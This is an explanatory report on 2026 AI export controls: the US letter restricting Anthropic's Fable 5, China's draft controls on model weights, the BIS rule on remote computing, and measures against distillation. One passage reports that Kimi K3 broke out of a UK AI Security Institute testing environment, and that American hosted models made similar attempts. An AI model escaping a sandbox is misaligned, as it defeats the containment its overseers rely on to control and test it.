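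US export law lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule or taking public comment. In April 2025 the department used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's sales of the H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. The only public record of the letter was Nvidia's notice to investors.

In its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the department applied export controls to the use of a hosted model. The controls restricted questions sent to the model and the answers it returned, while the weights stayed on machines that Anthropic used. The 2025 Diffusion Rule had not restricted API access.

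Anthropic could comply with the letter because every request to Fable 5 went through its service. If it had published the weights on the day of release, the letter would have arrived several days too late to stop people from copying them.

A rule restricting foreigners' access is even harder to apply than a geoblock. An internet address shows roughly where a customer is, but not their citizenship, and American export rules can treat showing technology to a foreign student in Ohio as an export. To comply strictly, a company has to check its customers' identities or withdraw the model from far more people than the rule covers.

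The order's value is hard to judge without knowing exactly what officials feared. If they wanted the extra safeguards on Fable 5, they got them in 19 days, a little faster than Italy's data protection authority got its changes from OpenAI in 2023. But the order also gave foreign customers a reason to doubt every hosted American model. At a G7 summit lunch that month with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their models.

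Those customers had a downloadable alternative in GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in mid-June under the MIT licence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later judged it comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released about six months earlier. A company that moved from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 would therefore have got a noticeably weaker model, but one that nobody could withdraw. There seem to be no figures on how many companies switched. Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2026, but they were already popular there before the order.

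### The US debate over Chinese models

On 16 July, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The launch made Chinese models harder for American officials to ignore, and Moonshot published the weights later that month. A leaderboard is only one measure, however. In May, CAISI had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the best American models.

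The security case for limiting these models is that nobody can monitor a downloaded copy or close the account of someone who misuses it. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. They also report that Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to break into other companies' websites.

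OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that American hosted models made such attempts that summer, so keeping weights private does not prevent every kind of accident. It mainly helps against deliberate misuse, because a host can notice a pattern of attacks. Even for misuse, the CrowdStrike finding doesn't show how much risk the open-weight model added, because the hackers might have succeeded with other tools.

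Countries that wanted to depend on neither the United States nor China had few options. Those two countries control roughly 90% of the computing power used to develop the most advanced models, and many national projects start from an American or Chinese model. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its SEA-LION model to a Qwen base. South Korea reportedly dropped the company Naver from its national model programme for relying on components that others had trained. A rule against such components is much harder to enforce than a ban on a named app, because officials have to find out which weights a developer started from, and the model's page may not list them.

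US officials had been preparing a replacement for the Diffusion Rule all year. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, sent a draft to White House reviewers in February and withdrew it in March. In July its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that action on AI and semiconductors "is coming". Lawyers writing in the National Law Review thought the new rule might cover models, access to them and perhaps their outputs.

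The rule BIS issued in November covered chips and computing power. It did not limit downloads of Chinese models, and it removed the existing control on unpublished weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Commerce Department can still write to individual companies, as it did to Anthropic, but it no longer has a general rule for model weights.

### China's draft catalogue

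China had proposed its own control on weights a month earlier. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI (MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026)). The rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the "core technology" of a large model. This includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), the source code, the architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster. ChinaTalk (2026) explains that a model would qualify if it met any one of three tests:

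- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten.

The first test uses the same number as President Biden's 2023 executive order and the Diffusion Rule. The third is much vaguer. A model could qualify on its overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency or volume of use, and the draft does not name an organisation to do the ranking.

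Two more tests concern training data. China would ban exports of models trained on "core data", its most sensitive legal category, and require licences for those trained on "important data". Developers could avoid the second test if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and they met several other conditions, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the size test applies only to models trained on important data, but this appears to be a misreading, since ChinaTalk and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both treat the tests as separate.

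The draft would also ban exports of AI tools that write and disguise malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The ban would cover high-performance agents for use in such systems too. AI tools for finding software flaws above a certain level would need only a licence, presumably because defenders also use them.

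### Which models meet a threshold

ChinaTalk used estimates from Epoch AI to check Chinese models against the tests as of 20 October.

| Test | Chinese models that meet it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ training operations | None released so far; the largest took about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Global top ten | Uncertain, because it depends on the ranking |

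Kimi K3 passes the size test easily, with 2.8 trillion parameters, but is probably nowhere near the first threshold. It uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, so the usual formula gives:

tokens needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) = about 160 trillion

That is almost 11 times as many tokens as DeepSeek used to train V3. Chinese developers have less computing power than American ones and favour mixture-of-experts models, so a limit on operations alone would have missed all their leading models.

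The size test has the opposite weakness, because a developer can choose how many parameters to use. A developer planning a model with 2.1 trillion parameters could cut it to 1.9 trillion and lose very little. In November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. If that is even partly true, parameter count is a poor guide to what a model can do.

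The top-ten test could cover smaller models that the other two do not. Six Chinese models led OpenRouter's ranking of models by use in the summer of 2026. If Chinese officials accepted that ranking, a cheap and popular model could need a licence while a stronger, less popular one did not.

Models can also cross the threshold as they get larger. Z.AI designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion.

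Technology that meets a threshold does not always need a licence, because the ministries excluded anything already public through open-source release or academic papers. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July, so people could keep sharing them, but Moonshot would still need a licence for its unpublished training code and checkpoints. BIS had exempted published weights from the Diffusion Rule for much the same reason. Both exemptions encourage companies to publish early, and ChinaTalk points out that Chinese developers have an incentive to release their largest models before the catalogue becomes final.

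### Registration and automatic licences

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the Ministry of Commerce before they export any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports already under way. They must register when they sell the technology abroad, license it for use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner, or when the ministry asks them to. They report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at roughly what price.

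The duty to register a change of owner recalls the case of Manus, a Chinese agent company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed.

It is less clear how the duty applies to a company that puts weights on Hugging Face, where there is no buyer, price or single destination. But the registration form has a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. On 22 October a social-media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster claimed that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, could not verify this, and neither company immediately replied to Reuters. If the claim is true, officials already expect developers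 to register before publishing weights, and approved at least two developers in under a week.

The ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source releases once the catalogue is final. A spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* said these exports could go ahead once registered. This would make open release quick and predictable, but it would also give the government a list of planned releases and an easy point at which to start refusing them later. Akin noted on 20 November that the ministry had not yet given all the details.

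China would let a company offer a restricted model abroad through an API, an app or a website without a licence, because the core technology would not move to a foreign recipient. Installing the same model on a foreign customer's computers would count as an export, though a Chinese company could get an automatic licence to install it on its own overseas servers. The US Commerce Department had done nearly the reverse in June, when it restricted foreigners' use of two Anthropic models. It had no need to restrict the models' weights, because Anthropic had never released them.

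The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. There is no sign that the ministries had finalised it by early December, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still calls it a proposal. The registration duty was in force, but the licence requirements were not.

Some companies had already become more cautious. By mid-November Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson connect these decisions to the draft and to other signals from the Chinese government. The draft singles out cyber abilities, so the link is more convincing for Tencent and Moonshot than for Alibaba, which withheld its weights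 while the ministry was promising to make open releases easy. Alibaba also sells access to its models, which would be reason enough to withhold the weights.

### The November rule on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia or Indonesia. US officials had told cloud companies that the export rules did not cover computing power provided as a service, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. BIS closed this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule that took effect on 19 November (BIS, 2026).

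Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Data centres that share work count together, so a Chinese company can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run across several buildings.

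An H100 can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and developers typically achieve around 40% of that in training. At that rate, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

| Task | Computing needed | Time or chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model like DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations | About four months on 750 H100s |
| Train a model as large as China's largest so far | 2 × 10²⁵ operations | Just over two years on 750 H100s |
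| Run one copy of Kimi K3 | A 1.56 TB file in memory | 32 H100s |

Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore rent enough chips to run more than 20 copies of Kimi K3, or to train a model that would have been good in 2024, but not enough to train a competitive flagship in a reasonable time. Chinese companies that serve millions of customers from foreign data centres could also exceed the limit, but BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use.

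The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre in Europe starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if Nvidia shipped the chips years ago. Operators already renting above the limit had 90 days to get one. In guidance on 1 December, BIS gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 and said it would judge requests case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

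Suppliers have to ask whether a data centre's customers have Chinese owners, and they must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Anthropic began asking the same question about its own customers in 2025, and in both cases a small company can hide its owner. But 750 H100s are much harder to hide than a chatbot account, because the contract would be worth millions of dollars and only a limited number of data centres could fulfil it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is also required when someone else rents the computing power to train models for Chinese companies, so those companies cannot avoid the rule by hiring a foreign company to do the training.

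BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. It considered these countries more likely than most to let chips reach forbidden customers. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries. The Information reported that Moonshot had already scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre.

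A court could still narrow the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote computing. This suggests that BIS had doubted whether existing law was enough. BIS also issued the rule without first asking for comments, and its announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

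### Distillation

American developers were meanwhile trying to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models, the way Stanford had distilled one of OpenAI's to make Alpaca. In September 2026 Anthropic claimed to have seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Companies try to hide this reasoning because another model can learn more from it than from the answer alone.

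These accusations come from competitors. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can improve its architecture and also train on another model's answers.

At 1,000 tokens each, even 200 million exchanges would total only 200 billion tokens, just over 1% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Distillation therefore can't replace pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from huge amounts of text. It is more useful in post-training, when the developer teaches the model to reason, write code or use tools. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation should first affect updates to existing models, whereas the limits on overseas computing will mostly affect the large pretraining runs for new flagship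 models.

The owner of a hosted model can look for suspicious patterns, close accounts and hide the model's reasoning, but it can't do much about answers that someone has already collected. A developer who loses access to one model can also switch to another. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become difficult to use.

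### The reported delays

Reuters reported on 26 November that these measures were slowing Chinese developers. Two unnamed people said Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but had not done so. One of them blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation, and said the new limits on computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI did not respond.

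The two people agree that GLM-5.5 is late, but the explanation comes from just one of them, who called distillation only part of the cause. The November rule can hardly explain why Z.AI missed its original date, because BIS announced it on 15 November and gave existing services three months to get licences. Training runs also fall behind for ordinary technical reasons. At about 3 trillion parameters, GLM-5.5 would exceed China's proposed size threshold, so Z.AI may have had paperwork to complete in China, although nobody has reported that this delayed the model.

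Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person who knows its operations said the company expected the six-month interval between releases to stretch to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, and guessed that Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. But Moonshot may keep some of that computing power, because BIS could grant licences to the data centres it uses, and the company has been looking for more capacity in Europe. It also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

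Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely most on foreign data centres, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. Any future delay at Z.AI would therefore be harder to blame on the November rule, and a delay at Moonshot might not delay Chinese open-weight models as a whole. If DeepSeek published an equally good model in January, users would notice little difference.

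### The next model and existing copies

The chip rule and the measures against distillation restrict what a developer needs to make a new model. Someone who runs Kimi K3 doesn't need those things, because the model is already trained and its file contains whatever it learned from its own developers or from Claude.

The chip rule also depends on where a data centre's customers have their headquarters, not where a model comes from. A French company can serve Kimi K3 to French customers on any number of chips without a licence under the rule, while a Chinese company may need one to use the same amount of computing power in the same building. The rule could therefore make it harder for Moonshot to serve its own model from outside China than for its foreign competitors to do so.

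If new Chinese models arrive less often, existing copies will fall further behind. Chan expects the gap with the best American models to widen in the near term, but he also thinks the shift to Chinese chips could eventually leave Chinese developers less exposed to foreign restrictions. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Developers that learn to train on those systems would no longer need the rented Nvidia chips that give the United States its leverage.
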